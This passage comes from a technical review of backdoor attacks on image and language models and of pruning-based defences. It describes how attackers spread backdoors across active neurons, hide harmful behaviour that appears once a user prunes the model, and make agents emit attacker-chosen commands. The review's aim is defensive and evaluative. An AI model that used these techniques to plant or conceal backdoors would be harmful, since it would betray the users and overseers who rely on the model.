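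A defender could probably counter the scaling by measuring relative changes in activation. The trigger raises neuron E's activation from 0.1 to 7.0, a seventyfold increase that scaling doesn't alter. The defender could also multiply each difference in activation by the size of the neuron's outgoing weights, which the attack has to enlarge.

Tan and Shokri also designed a more general attack that does not depend on scale. During training, a second network called the discriminator examines the activations in one layer and tries to tell whether the picture contained the trigger. The main network learns to classify pictures as the attacker wants and to make the discriminator fail:

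$$\min\; L\big(f(x), y\big) - \lambda\, L_D\big(D(h(x)), B(x)\big).$$

Here $L$ is the classification error, $y$ is the label the attacker wants, $h(x)$ are the layer's activations and $D$ is the discriminator. $B(x)$ is 1 for a picture with the trigger and 0 otherwise, and $L_D$ is the discriminator's error, weighted by $\lambda$. If the training succeeds, clean and triggered pictures produce similar activations in that layer, so a defence that compares them has little difference to detect.

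This attack was less effective against pruning. It took 1,000 passes through the training data, whereas 30 were enough to defeat two methods that filter out poisoned examples. Pruning eventually removed the backdoor from a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10, but by then clean accuracy had fallen to 20%. The network must also recognise the trigger before the layer that the discriminator examines, so pruning an earlier layer might work better.

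### Different layers for pruning and fine-tuning

The attacker's dilemma of 2018 assumes that a backdoor is either in dormant neurons, which the defender can prune, or in active ones, which fine-tuning can change. In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin use both kinds of neuron, in different layers. They edit the weights of a trained network without poisoning any training data, so they can choose each layer's neurons separately.

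In the convolutional layers, which fine-pruning prunes, the attackers use filters that clean pictures activate. They replace a few filters that the network does not need with filters that respond to the trigger. To avoid obvious outliers, they keep every new weight below the largest weight already in the layer. They then prune the network as a defender would, and choose different filters if pruning removes the ones they altered.

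In the fully connected layers near the output, which fine-pruning does not prune, the attackers set the biases so that the chosen neurons are at or near zero on clean pictures and active when the trigger is present. Fine-tuning on clean pictures then produces almost no gradient for these neurons' weights and sends almost none back through them to the altered filters. The filters, by contrast, are active on clean pictures and also connect to other neurons, so fine-tuning may still change them.

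The attack succeeded at least 96% of the time on four image datasets and lowered clean accuracy by at most about 3 points. The attacker needed only 50 to 250 sample images and no access to the training data.

After fine-tuning for five passes through the whole test set, the handcrafted backdoors still had success rates of 88% to 100%, compared with 82% to 100% for ordinary poisoned networks. The handcrafted backdoors usually had the higher rate, by up to 6 points. Setting the biases therefore seems to have helped them survive, but fine-tuning did not remove the ordinary backdoors either.

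The fine-pruning results are more mixed. The table gives attack success rates in per cent at a 5% loss of clean accuracy. SVHN is a collection of house-number photographs.

| Dataset and trigger | Ordinary poisoning | Handcrafted |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, checkerboard | 69 | 96 |
| SVHN, random pattern | 80 | 89 |
| CIFAR-10, white square | 95 | 90 |
| CIFAR-10, checkerboard | 93 | 84 |
| CIFAR-10, random pattern | 96 | 82 |
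| CIFAR-10, watermark | 98 | 81 |

The handcrafted backdoors survived in every case, but on CIFAR-10 the ordinary ones survived even better. Since the defence failed there even without an adaptive attacker, the four CIFAR-10 rows do not show that avoiding rarely active filters helped. Only the two SVHN rows are evidence that it did. The rates may also come from networks that had not yet been fine-tuned, since fine-tuning usually restores some of the accuracy lost to pruning.

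The researchers also tested whether Neural Cleanse would detect their backdoors. On handwritten digits, a checkerboard trigger larger than 12 by 12 pixels reduced the detection rate to 10%, and the attack still succeeded more than 98% of the time. An 8-by-8 trigger avoided detection altogether if the researchers accepted a success rate of 93%.

The limit on individual weights may not be enough to evade Channel Lipschitz Pruning, which scores whole filters. Suppose each filter has nine weights and the largest weight in the layer is 0.5. A typical filter with one weight of 0.5 and eight of 0.1 has a length of $\sqrt{0.25 + 0.08} \approx 0.57$. An inserted filter whose weights are all 0.49 stays below the limit but has a length of 1.47. The researchers found no suspicious outliers in the distribution of weights, and neither random noise nor clipping the weights reduced attack success below 98%.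 These tests are weaker than a ranking designed to find backdoor filters.

### Using the defender's rule during training

An attacker can also apply the defender's rule while training the network. Xu and Koffas (2025) do this with Channel Lipschitz Pruning in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*. They first measured how strongly the trigger changed each neuron's output in backdoored networks. Even invisible triggers changed the outputs of some neurons far more than the rest. None of the 12 attacks they tested on CIFAR-10 withstood every pruning or fine-tuning defence.

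Their own attack, Grond, is designed to prevent such neurons from forming. After each pass through the training data, the attacker finds the neurons the defender would delete, replaces their weights with the layer's average and continues training. The network has to relearn the backdoor in other neurons. Over many rounds the backdoor spreads through the network, so no small group of neurons should stand out.

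The trigger also helps because the victim network already tends to respond to it, so the backdoor requires smaller changes to that network's weights. The trigger is a faint pattern that the attacker computes on a separately trained network to push any picture towards the target class. The attacker adds it only to training pictures of the target class and leaves their labels unchanged.

The table gives attack success rates (%) on CIFAR-10 for a ResNet-18 with 5% poisoned data. AdvDoor and Narcissus also use triggers computed on another network. DFBA edits the weights by hand and runs the backdoor through a single neuron in each layer except the last.

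| Attack | No defence | Fine-pruning | Adversarial Neuron Pruning | Channel Lipschitz Pruning | Reconstructive pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100 | 71.7 | 1.1 | 49.0 | 13.8 |
| DFBA | 100 | 0.0 | 9.6 | 9.6 | 0.9 |
| AdvDoor | 100 | 98.7 | 28.8 | 6.1 | 44.6 |
| Narcissus | 99.6 | 96.5 | 49.2 | 97.8 | 94.6 |
| Grond | 98.0 | 99.7 | 94.0 | 87.9 | 85.2 |

Grond was the only attack with a success rate above 85% after all four defences, and clean accuracy stayed above 91%. It did similarly well against five kinds of fine-tuning. Even sharpness-aware fine-tuning, which reduces unusually large weights, left attack success at 80.1%. Grond also succeeded more than 93% of the time against Channel Lipschitz Pruning in networks trained on traffic signs and on photographs in 200 ImageNet classes.

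DFBA, which uses a single chain of neurons, did no better than chance after any of the pruning methods. This suggests that editing weights by hand does not by itself protect a backdoor from pruning, although DFBA has fewer safeguards than the attack by Hong, Carlini and Kurakin.

Narcissus survived three of the four defences without adjusting its weights during training, so a well-chosen trigger may explain part of Grond's success. Xu and Koffas also tested the weight adjustment with other attacks, and it made most of them harder to remove. Some of Grond's remaining success may not come from a backdoor, because a pattern designed to push pictures towards one class can also mislead a clean network, and pruning would not be expected to remove that effect.

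### A backdoor learned from correctly labelled examples

Grond's attacker controls the whole training process, whereas the attacker in *Temporal Poisoning* (Riaño, Picek and colleagues, 2026) can only alter some training examples of the target class and cannot change their labels. The study concerns spiking neural networks, whose neurons accumulate input over time and emit a pulse when the total reaches a threshold. These networks often process data from cameras that record each change in brightness as a separate event.

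The trigger changes the timing of the events, for example by squeezing a whole recording into one short burst. It adds and removes no events, so the total at each pixel stays the same. At least one of three such triggers reached a 100% success rate in five of the six combinations of network and dataset. On moving handwritten digits, altering 59 of 60,000 recordings was enough.

Riaño and colleagues then pruned the layer before the output, starting with the neurons that fired least on clean recordings and stopping once clean accuracy had fallen by 4 points. Attack success did not change in three of the six combinations. In the other three it fell by 12, 25 and 28 points, with standard errors of 11, 14 and 27 points over three training runs, so these declines may be largely due to chance.

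They say the backdoor survives because correctly labelled examples force the network to learn the trigger with neurons it already uses for clean inputs. That is plausible for these networks but cannot be a general rule, because in Wu and Wang's tests fine-pruning nearly eliminated a backdoor learned from correctly labelled photographs. The backdoor's survival may also depend on something specific to spiking networks or to triggers based on timing.

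The researchers did not fine-tune the pruned networks. They expect fine-tuning to restore clean accuracy without removing the backdoor, but according to the 2018 reasoning, fine-tuning can alter a backdoor in active neurons. Their detector, which counts the events in each time step, found nearly all the altered recordings, so a defender with access to the training data could remove them before training.

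### Backdoors that pruning activates

The attack in *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts*, by Tian and colleagues (2021), relies on the user's own pruning to activate the backdoor. If it succeeds, the network $f_\theta$ with weights $\theta$ satisfies

$$f_\theta(x) = f_\theta(T(x)) = y, \qquad f_{\theta\odot m}(x) = y, \qquad f_{\theta\odot m}(T(x)) = y_{\text{target}},$$

where $T(x)$ is the input $x$ with the trigger, $y$ is the correct label and $m$ contains a 0 for each weight that pruning deletes and a 1 for each weight it keeps. The full network ignores the trigger, and the pruned one obeys it.

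This is possible because the attacker can predict roughly which weights the user will delete. Suppose one weight of 3 pushes a neuron towards the attacker's label and thirty weights of −0.1 cancel it. If all the inputs are 1, the total is $3 - 30 \times 0.1 = 0$. A user who deletes the smallest weights removes those thirty and leaves a total of 3. The large weight survives for the same reason as in earlier attacks, but here the attacker also needs the user to delete the small weights.

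In *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (CVPR 2026), Yang, Xu and colleagues tested such an attack on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The trigger worked on 0.40% of pictures before pruning and on 99.99% after the user pruned half the network, so testing the original network for a backdoor would have revealed almost nothing. But clean accuracy fell from 90.93% to 81.74%, and a user willing to lose at most 4 points would have rejected the pruned network.

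### Language models that turn harmful when pruned

*Fewer Weights, More Problems* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to language models. Users often prune these models to save memory, and vLLM, a popular program for running them, supports three pruning methods. The attacker publishes a model that behaves well but becomes harmful once a user prunes it. Pruning takes the place of a trigger phrase, so this is not a backdoor in the usual sense.

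The attacker first estimates which weights a user is likely to delete, then trains the harmful behaviour into weights that pruning will probably keep. Further training hides the behaviour by changing only the 1% or 5% of weights that pruning is most likely to delete.

The attacker does not know which pruning method the user will choose, but the methods produce similar rankings. Magnitude pruning scores a weight $w$ by its absolute value. Wanda also considers the inputs that the weight multiplies, and SparseGPT uses a more complicated formula:

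$$s_{\text{mag}} = |w|, \qquad s_{\text{Wanda}} = |w|\,\|x\|, \qquad s_{\text{SparseGPT}} = \frac{w^2}{\big[(X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}\big]_{jj}}.$$

$X$ contains the layer's inputs for a set of sample texts, $x$ is the column of $X$ that the weight multiplies, $j$ is that column's index, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a small constant. If the columns are orthogonal and $\lambda$ is zero, the SparseGPT score becomes $w^2\|x\|^2$, the square of the Wanda score, so both scores rank the weights in the same order.

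Egashira and colleagues therefore used only Wanda scores, which they calculated on the original model with different sample texts from those the user would later choose. In most cases, the user's pruning still deleted more than 99% of the weights that had hidden the harmful behaviour.

The table shows how often three attacked models of 7 to 8 billion parameters behaved as the attacker wanted. Each cell gives the lowest and highest rate among the three, in per cent. The percentages in the headings are the share of weights deleted.

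| Behaviour | Unpruned | Magnitude, 20% | SparseGPT, 50% | Wanda, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering harmful requests | 2.0–9.3 | 92.3–95.7 | 36.0–89.3 | 80.7–93.0 |
| Refusing harmless requests | 0.5–2.1 | 92.7–95.5 | 67.8–98.7 | 97.2–98.4 |
| Inserting a brand name | 0.1–0.9 | 61.5–94.3 | 34.0–62.1 | 96.6–99.5 |

Pruning also made the original models answer more harmful requests, but at most 22% of them in these settings. Before pruning, the attacked version of one model, Llama 3.1, answered fewer harmful requests than the original, which could make it more attractive to download.

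The attack was less reliable against SparseGPT, which adjusts the remaining weights to make up for those it deletes. When SparseGPT deleted two of every four consecutive weights in Llama 3.1, the attacked model answered 19.3% of harmful requests, hardly more than the 18.7% that the original model answered after the same pruning.

### Can the user prevent the activation?

Egashira and colleagues tried several defences against the version that answers harmful requests. In one, they gave the pruning method harmful requests paired with refusals as its sample texts. With SparseGPT, this reduced the attack's success rates on the three models from 36.0–89.3% to at most 3.7%, but scores on general benchmarks fell by an average of 3.6 points. With Wanda, the success rates stayed between 86.7% and 93.3%. The researchers suggest that SparseGPT makes better use of the refusals because it adjusts the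 remaining weights.

Another defence was to restore the weights that had hidden the behaviour. When the researchers restored exactly those weights, the attack's success rate fell to 14% or less. A real user would have to guess from the altered model which weights to restore. After Wanda pruning, restoring the weights ranked lowest in the altered model left success rates of 35.7% to 75.3%.

Fine-tuning the pruned model on general instructions did not help. Adding examples of refusals reduced the attack's success rate to nearly zero within five training steps, although the researchers tried this on only one model. This defence also requires the user to know what kind of harmful behaviour to correct.

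A simpler precaution is to run safety tests on the pruned model, since that is the version the user will deploy. A model that answers most harmful requests or refuses most harmless ones would fail obvious tests. Testing would not work against the 2021 attack, because the image network it targets misbehaves after pruning only when the trigger is present.

Yang and colleagues propose a defence for image networks that the user applies before pruning. It is based on the network's logits, the scores it gives each class before choosing the highest. A backdoor works by raising the target class's logit above the others, so the defence increases the gap that a trigger would have to overcome:

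1. The defender makes the network forget its clean task and identifies the class it still favours as the probable target.
2. The defender trains the network on clean pictures of the other classes until the suspected class's logit is well below the highest of the others.
3. The defender prunes the inputs to the final layer whose weights for the suspected class changed most, then fine-tunes the network.

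For each clean picture outside the suspected class $c$, the main penalty in the second step is

$$\max\big(0,\; z_c - \max_{j\ne c} z_j + m_1\big),$$

where $z_j$ is the logit of class $j$ and $m_1$ is the required gap, set to 3. If the suspected class has a logit of 4 and the highest other logit is 5, the penalty is 2. If the suspected class's logit falls to 1, the gap is 4 and the penalty is zero.

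With clean data equal to 1% of the test set, this defence reduced the pruning-activated attack's success rate from 99.99% to 1.54%, measured after the user had pruned half the network. Clean accuracy was 84.08%, slightly higher than without the defence. The average success rate of nine ordinary attacks fell from 96.80% to 0.53%.

Yang and colleagues list reconstructive pruning and Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning among the methods that fail against pruning-activated backdoors, but in their own results these two reduced the attack's success rate to 7.56% and 4.71%. The new defence did better, but these two older methods had already removed most of the effect. Fine-pruning failed, with a success rate of 83.01%.

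The comparison covers only one pruning-activated attack, on one dataset. The method assumes that the backdoor has a single target class, so it may not work on a backdoor that shifts every label by one. It also does not apply directly to the language-model attack. An attacker who expected the method could try to make the network favour a harmless class after forgetting its clean task, so that the defender suppresses the wrong class.

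### Can any defence remove every backdoor?

*Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* argues that no defence can prevent arbitrary backdoors, because an attacker who knows the defence can adjust the weights to evade it. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin also believe that for any particular backdoored network, some defence exists that would detect the backdoor. They therefore expect neither attackers nor defenders to win permanently.

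The user of a neural network has been compared to a company that orders a program and receives only the compiled file. Tools can find known malicious code or remove code that never runs, much as pruning removes dormant neurons, but no tool can identify every new backdoor.

They give two technical reasons for pessimism. First, an attacker who alters a picture may be able to change about a thousand pixels by a few per cent each, whereas an attacker who edits a network can change millions or billions of weights by any amount. Second, checking what a network does is NP-hard in general, which means no known method solves every case efficiently, and for some recurrent networks certain properties are impossible to compute.

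These reasons do not prove that backdoors are impossible to remove. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and a defender may be able to remove a backdoor without first finding it. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin acknowledge that fine-tuning for long enough always works, because it eventually amounts to training from scratch. Their conclusion is therefore most convincing for defences that require much less computation than training a new network. The attacker also has to deliver the model before the user chooses a defence, so the user can apply a method that did not exist when the attacker built the backdoor.

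The researchers suggest that users stop accepting arbitrary networks and ask the supplier to prove how the network was trained. The supplier could use a zk-SNARK, a short cryptographic proof that a computation was done correctly, which others can check without repeating it. The user would specify the data and training procedure, and the supplier would prove that the delivered weights resulted from them. This would rule out later edits to the weights, but not a backdoor from poisoned examples in the user's own data.

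Such proofs were not practical in 2022. Training a large network takes an enormous number of calculations, and small differences in how processors round numbers can change the result, which makes the computation hard to verify.

Another suggestion is to build networks in which a person can understand every connection. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin doubt that this would be enough, because a connection with a useful purpose can also have a malicious one. They add that if a person could follow a network line by line, an ordinary program could perform the network's task.

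## Pruning backdoors out of language models, 2021–2026

Most of the networks discussed so far classify pictures. With language models, a developer usually pre-trains the model on a large amount of text, and users then download it and fine-tune it for their own tasks. An attacker who alters the model before the download doesn't know what those tasks will be.

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models*, showed that this hardly matters. Their attack, NeuBA, targets the model's output representation, the list of numbers that summarises an input and that the user's classifier turns into a label. The attacker adds a second task to pre-training, so that the altered model $f_B$ satisfies

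$$f_B(x) \approx f(x), \qquad f_B(T(x)) = v_t,$$

where $f$ is the original model, $T(x)$ the input $x$ with trigger $t$, and $v_t$ a fixed representation that belongs to that trigger. Any classifier must give $v_t$ some label, so every text with the trigger gets that label. The attacker can't choose the label, which depends on the random numbers from which the user's classifier starts. Zhang and colleagues therefore used six triggers with very different representations, to make it likely that each label had at least one.

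The backdoor survived when BERT, a language model widely used for classifying text, was fine-tuned on film reviews, toxic posts and spam. For each label, the best trigger succeeded between 91.9% and 100% of the time, and performance on clean text stayed within half a point of an unaltered model's. The triggers were rare symbols, so nothing in fine-tuning pushed the model to change its response to them. With triggers that did occur in the user's data, attack success on spam fell below 20%.

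Fine-pruning worked best of the defences that Zhang and colleagues tried. The table gives attack success, in per cent, for the two labels of each task. VGG-16 is the image network from the compression experiments.

| Model and task | Attack success before | After fine-pruning | Clean score, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, film reviews | 100 / 93.0 | 8.7 / 12.5 | 93.2 → 92.0 |
| BERT, toxic posts | 99.9 / 91.9 | 9.3 / 44.6 | 80.7 → 80.0 |
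| BERT, spam | 99.2 / 92.5 | 2.1 / 2.0 | 98.7 → 98.6 |
| VGG-16, waste | 100 / 100 | 82.1 / 11.0 | 92.6 → 91.8 |
| VGG-16, cats and dogs | 100 / 100 | 8.5 / 24.2 | 96.1 → 91.0 |
| VGG-16, two traffic signs | 100 / 100 | 0.6 / 42.0 | 99.9 → 99.7 |

The researchers called pruning "a promising direction", which seems fair for 2021, but their figures make the defence look better than it is. For each dataset, they tried deleting between 10% and 60% of the neurons and chose a share that both resisted NeuBA and preserved clean performance. A defender without the trigger could check only clean performance.

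Pruning worked against one backdoor in pre-trained language models, but *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021) reports that it did not work against another. Deleting a few dormant neurons lowered clean accuracy without affecting the triggers, and deleting more damaged both.

### What a defender can delete in a transformer

BERT and most later language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes a representation of each token through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which combines information across tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. The attention part has several attention heads that run in parallel. The feed-forward part contains the neurons, often more than 10,000 per layer.

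A defender can delete feed-forward neurons, whole attention heads or single weights. Attention heads are a coarse unit, since the standard BERT has only 144. Single weights are the finest unit, and compression methods such as Wanda and SparseGPT delete them.

In most recent models, a feed-forward neuron has two sets of incoming weights, $g$ and $u$. Its activation is

$$a = \mathrm{silu}(g\cdot h)\,(u\cdot h), \qquad \mathrm{silu}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}},$$

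where $h$ is the token's representation. The first factor works as a gate. If $g\cdot h$ is 5, the gate's value is about 4.97, and if it is −5, the value is about −0.03, so the neuron adds almost nothing.

This makes dormancy harder to measure than with the ReLU. The gate is almost never exactly zero, so counting zeros, as Hu and colleagues did, would find few dormant neurons. Activations can also be negative. A neuron that alternates between 4 and −4 has a mean of zero but is not dormant, so a defender should average the absolute values.

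Several earlier studies found that only some neurons respond strongly to any one token. The gate helps explain this sparsity, because it stays nearly closed unless the token's representation matches the neuron's weights. But a neuron that responds weakly to most tokens may still be essential for a few. For example, a neuron that never responds to recipes may be necessary for writing Python, and a defender whose clean data consists of recipes would delete it.

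Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in the Microsoft study *Lazare, veni foras*, call neurons dormant if switching them off barely changes the model's predictions on ordinary inputs. In two of the models they tested, they could switch off 128 neurons in a single layer with very little average change. Transformers evidently have spare capacity too, although this test depends on which inputs count as ordinary.

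### Pruning attention heads

For each token, an attention head calculates how much weight to give every token in the text. These attention weights add up to 1. BERT puts a special marker at the start of each text and classifies the text from the marker's final representation, so the marker's attention weights help determine which words affect the label.

Zhao, Xu and Yuan (2024), in *Defense against Backdoor Attack on Pre-trained Language Models via Head Pruning*, examined a BERT model with a backdoor that made it label negative film reviews as positive. One trigger was the word "bb", which received more than 90% of the marker's attention in five of the last layer's 12 heads. On clean text, these heads mostly spread their attention evenly.

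They measure the spread by the variance of the marker's attention weights $a_1, \dots, a_n$ over a text of $n$ tokens:

$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big(a_j-\frac1n\Big)^2.$$

The variance is 0 if every token gets an equal share and $1/n$ if one token gets everything. For 256 tokens, the maximum is about 0.0039. One of the five heads scored above 0.0035 on triggered reviews and below 0.0005 on clean ones, much like a neuron that is dormant until the trigger appears.

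Their defence, PURE, follows the outline of fine-pruning:

1. The user fine-tunes the downloaded model on clean data and calculates each head's mean variance.
2. The user deletes the heads with the lowest variance, one at a time, until accuracy falls below a threshold.
3. The user returns to the original download, removes the same heads and fine-tunes it again, with a penalty on attention that concentrates on single tokens.

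The penalty is needed because pruning misses some heads. One head gave most of its attention to the word "bad" in a clean review, but to "bb" when the trigger was present. Its high variance protects it from pruning, just as high activation on clean inputs protects a neuron. Zhao and colleagues could also have deleted more heads, up to 95%, but that would have reduced accuracy on clean text.

Later tests showed modest benefits. In *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2025) compared PURE with six other ways of choosing which heads to prune, again on BERT and film reviews. Their triggers, a particular sentence structure and a particular writing style, are harder to spot than an odd word. The table shows the percentage of negative reviews that the model labelled positive.

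| Defence | Sentence-structure trigger | Style trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 41.7 | 35.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a higher learning rate | 33.4 | 28.2 |
| PURE | 34.5 | 29.5 |
| Best of the six other methods | 31.7 | 28.1 |

The best method for the first trigger ranked heads by the size of the gradient of the clean error with respect to their weights. The best method for the second was a program that learned by trial and error which heads to delete. Neither was clearly better than fine-tuning with a higher learning rate, whose results varied by nearly 4 points between runs. Some of the remaining errors may be unrelated to the backdoor, since rewriting a review can also cause errors in a clean model.

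*Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) describes a defence that repairs and fine-tunes suspicious attention heads instead of only deleting them. This approach would suit a head that serves both the backdoor and the normal task.

### Why a generated action is harder to test than a label

All these tests involve classifiers with a handful of labels. Neural Cleanse could search for a trigger for every possible target because an image classifier has a fixed list of labels. A defender can't do this for a model that writes text, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $100{,}000^7 = 10^{35}$ possible outputs of seven tokens.

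Judging the output is also harder. A defender who knows the right label can easily recognise a wrong one, but two quite different answers to the same request can both be good. When a language model acts as an agent, using tools to run commands or edit files, the same command, such as deleting a folder, may be right in one task and disastrous in another.

The trigger may also appear in a file or web page that the agent reads halfway through its work. Each agent program uses its own command format, so a backdoor that works in one program may do nothing in the one where the defender tests it. The accuracy budget is also harder to define, because a general-purpose model has to hold conversations, write code and answer questions, and pruning may affect these abilities differently.

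### Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) deals with one kind of backdoor, in which a trigger makes a text-generating model answer harmful requests that it has learned to refuse. This narrows the problem, because the defender knows what kind of misbehaviour to look for.

The method is based on two observations. First, strings other than the attacker's trigger also worked. A backdoored Llama-2 model answered 70% of harmful test requests with the trigger "BadMagic", 52% with the fragment "dMagic" and 34% with "Bad". These numbers are hard to interpret without a result for the same requests with no trigger, since the attack may have weakened the model's refusals in general. Second, adding the trigger to a harmful request moved its representation in the middle layers towards those of harmless requests.

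The defender therefore searches for a string $m$ that makes the model treat harmful requests like harmless ones:

$$m^{*} = \arg\min_m \sum_{x,\,y} \mathrm{CE}\big(M(m\oplus x),\, M(y)\big).$$

Here $x$ runs over harmful requests and $y$ over harmless ones, $M$ gives the model's output probabilities, $\oplus$ puts the string in front of the request, and CE is the cross-entropy, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The search started from three exclamation marks and repeatedly replaced single tokens, using 50 harmful and 100 harmless requests.

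The strings it found were mostly gibberish and bore no relation to the attackers' triggers, but they worked about as well on average. This doesn't show that the strings reveal a backdoor, because the search adapts GCG, which finds strings that make ordinary safety-trained models answer harmful requests, and Li, Han and colleagues report no test on models without a backdoor. They also kept a string only if it reached 90% of the original trigger's success rate, and a real defender wouldn't know that rate.

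With these strings, the defender calculates two mean activations for each neuron: $A_{\text{trig}}$ for harmful requests with a string, and $A_{\text{norm}}$ for harmless requests and harmful requests without one. A neuron counts as critical to the backdoor if the string strongly raises an activation that was already positive,

$$A_{\text{norm}}>0, \qquad A_{\text{trig}}-A_{\text{norm}}>\eta, \qquad \frac{A_{\text{trig}}-A_{\text{norm}}}{A_{\text{norm}}}>\lambda,$$

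or if it reverses the sign and changes the value by more than $\eta$. The researchers set $\eta$ between 1 and 1.5 and $\lambda$ between 0.25 and 0.5, depending on the model. They apply the rules separately to the gate, to the second factor and to the layer's output, though for the gate they use only the first rule.

Neuron E from the six-neuron example rises from 0.1 to 7.0, so it easily qualifies. It would still qualify if the attacker had raised its clean activation to 2.0, because the difference would be 5.0 and the relative increase would be 2.5. As with Neural Cleanse, a high rank by clean activation does not protect the neuron.

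Despite its name, the method multiplies these neurons' weights by 0.1 rather than deleting them. (One list of settings gives 0.01, but the main results match those for 0.1.) Deleting the neurons entirely reduced Llama-3.1's score on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, from 48.9% to 0.5%, while a factor of 0.1 left it at 47.9%. These were only about 0.1% of the model's neurons, so the backdoor ran through neurons that the model also needs for ordinary work.

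### Results on six models

The main tests covered four attacks and five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. BadEdit and JailbreakEdit edit the weights directly, while VPI and SleeperAgent insert the backdoor through training. The researchers used 712 harmful requests that were not used in the search, and counted an attack as successful only if one classifier labelled the answer unsafe and another labelled it as following the request.

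The table gives the average attack success rate over the four attacks, then the HumanEval score, both in per cent. The last column shows results for the attackers' own triggers.

| Model | No defence | PURE | Safety fine-tuning | Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 82.4 / 11.3 | 20.9 / 1.2 | 54.1 / 10.8 | 10.5 / 10.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.1 / 49.0 | 58.9 / 0.6 | 52.7 / 30.9 | 0.2 / 47.6 |
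| Gemma-2-9B | 30.0 / 45.9 | 14.4 / 19.7 | 2.1 / 43.4 | 0.3 / 43.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.9 / 74.8 | 30.8 / 16.4 | 1.2 / 0.4 | 1.5 / 73.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.6 / 80.8 | 34.2 / 16.1 | 3.1 / 73.2 | 0.2 / 79.2 |

Average attack success across the five models fell from 65.2% to 2.5%, compared with 29.9% for Wanda, which was also tested as a defence. In Llama-2-70B, the largest model tested, attack success fell from 56.5% to 7.3%. The weakest results were for Llama-2-7B, where VPI and JailbreakEdit still succeeded about 16% of the time.

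The fall for the original triggers is the best evidence for the method. Pruning with Neural Cleanse had failed against the Trojaning Attack because Neural Cleanse reconstructed the wrong trigger. Here, either the found strings and the real triggers relied on many of the same neurons, or the damping made the models refuse harmful requests more firmly in general. Scores on everyday instructions changed by at most 1.5 points on average, so the models remained about as helpful with harmless requests.

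Li, Han and colleagues reported that the models kept 97% of their capability on average. The loss was larger in conversation, where Llama-3.1's score on MT-Bench, a ten-point scale, fell from 7.9 to 7.2. PURE's poor coding scores are weak evidence about the method itself, because its designers intended it for BERT classifiers.

They did not test an adaptive attacker, who might evade the defence's rules in several ways. A trigger that lowers a neuron's activation from 5 to 1 meets neither condition, so the defence would miss the suppression in that neuron. Tan and Shokri's scaling attack might also help, because dividing E's activations by 10 reduces the difference from 6.9 to 0.69, below the threshold of 1. The defender might still see the effect in the layer's output, which the scaling leaves unchanged. More simply, the attacker could choose a different kind of misbehaviour, since the defence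 searches only for broken refusals.

### A backdoor in a few dormant neurons

Zeng and colleagues tested such a backdoor, which they made by editing fewer than ten dormant neurons in an agent's language model. When a trigger appeared in the agent's work, the model produced a command chosen by the attacker. With seven neurons edited, an 8-billion-parameter model produced the command in at least 98.8% of recorded sessions with the trigger and in none of the test sessions without it.

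The command can accompany a harmless request, so a search for broken refusals would probably miss it. However, the researchers measured the rates from the model's predictions in recorded sessions and did not let triggered agents act freely. The attack also worked less well on a larger model.

The edits left traces in the weights. Zeng and colleagues trained a detector on weight statistics, without giving it an unaltered copy of the model for comparison. It flagged 32 of 35 edited checkpoints (91.4%) and 3 of 31 clean ones (9.7%). All the edited checkpoints were variants of three models with the same kind of edit, so the detector might do worse on other models or other kinds of edit.

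They also had two AI models inspect each checkpoint directly. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra identified 72.8% of the edited checkpoints but gave no verdict on 99% of the clean ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 labelled 93.2% of the clean checkpoints as clean, but also 41.2% of the edited ones.

A false-positive rate of 9.7% is a problem for a website that hosts many models. If a site hosted 100,000 models and one in 1,000 had such a backdoor, the detector would flag about 91 of the 100 backdoored models and about 9,700 of the others, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct. The detector is more useful for choosing which models to examine further, for instance by comparing them with the original release.

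Switching off these neurons before the edit hardly affects the model. Zeng and colleagues write that this low impact makes the neurons candidates for pruning, but "does not establish whether a given pruning rule removes the payload" (the attacker's command). The edit itself may change a neuron's rank. A rule based on weight size would keep a neuron like E, and one based on mean activation might stop too early or prune a different layer.

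### Why attackers would go back to dormant neurons

Since 2018, attackers who expected pruning have tried to keep their backdoors out of dormant neurons. The Microsoft attack uses dormant neurons again, which makes sense if the user is unlikely to prune. Liu and colleagues predicted in 2018 that attackers who expect only fine-tuning would do this.

The choice depends on how many users prune. Suppose a backdoor in dormant neurons works 99% of the time unless the user deletes those neurons, and one in active neurons works 80% of the time whether or not the user prunes. If a share $q$ of users delete the dormant neurons, the first is better for the attacker when

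$$0.99\,(1-q) > 0.80,$$

which means when $q$ is below about 19%. The numbers are invented, but the attacker also saves the effort of making active neurons serve two purposes.

Zeng and colleagues note that people often download models that others have fine-tuned, merged with another model or stored at lower numerical precision. None of these steps is meant to remove dormant neurons. Users who prune mostly want to save memory, so they delete small weights, which may leave a backdoor intact or even activate it.

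A defender could exploit this by deleting the neurons that least affect the model's output on a broad set of clean inputs. An attacker who expected this would have to return to active neurons, which are harder to use without affecting normal behaviour. But the defender would need clean inputs from every kind of task the model does, or pruning may remove an untested ability.

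## Tests of many attacks against many pruning defences, 2022–2026

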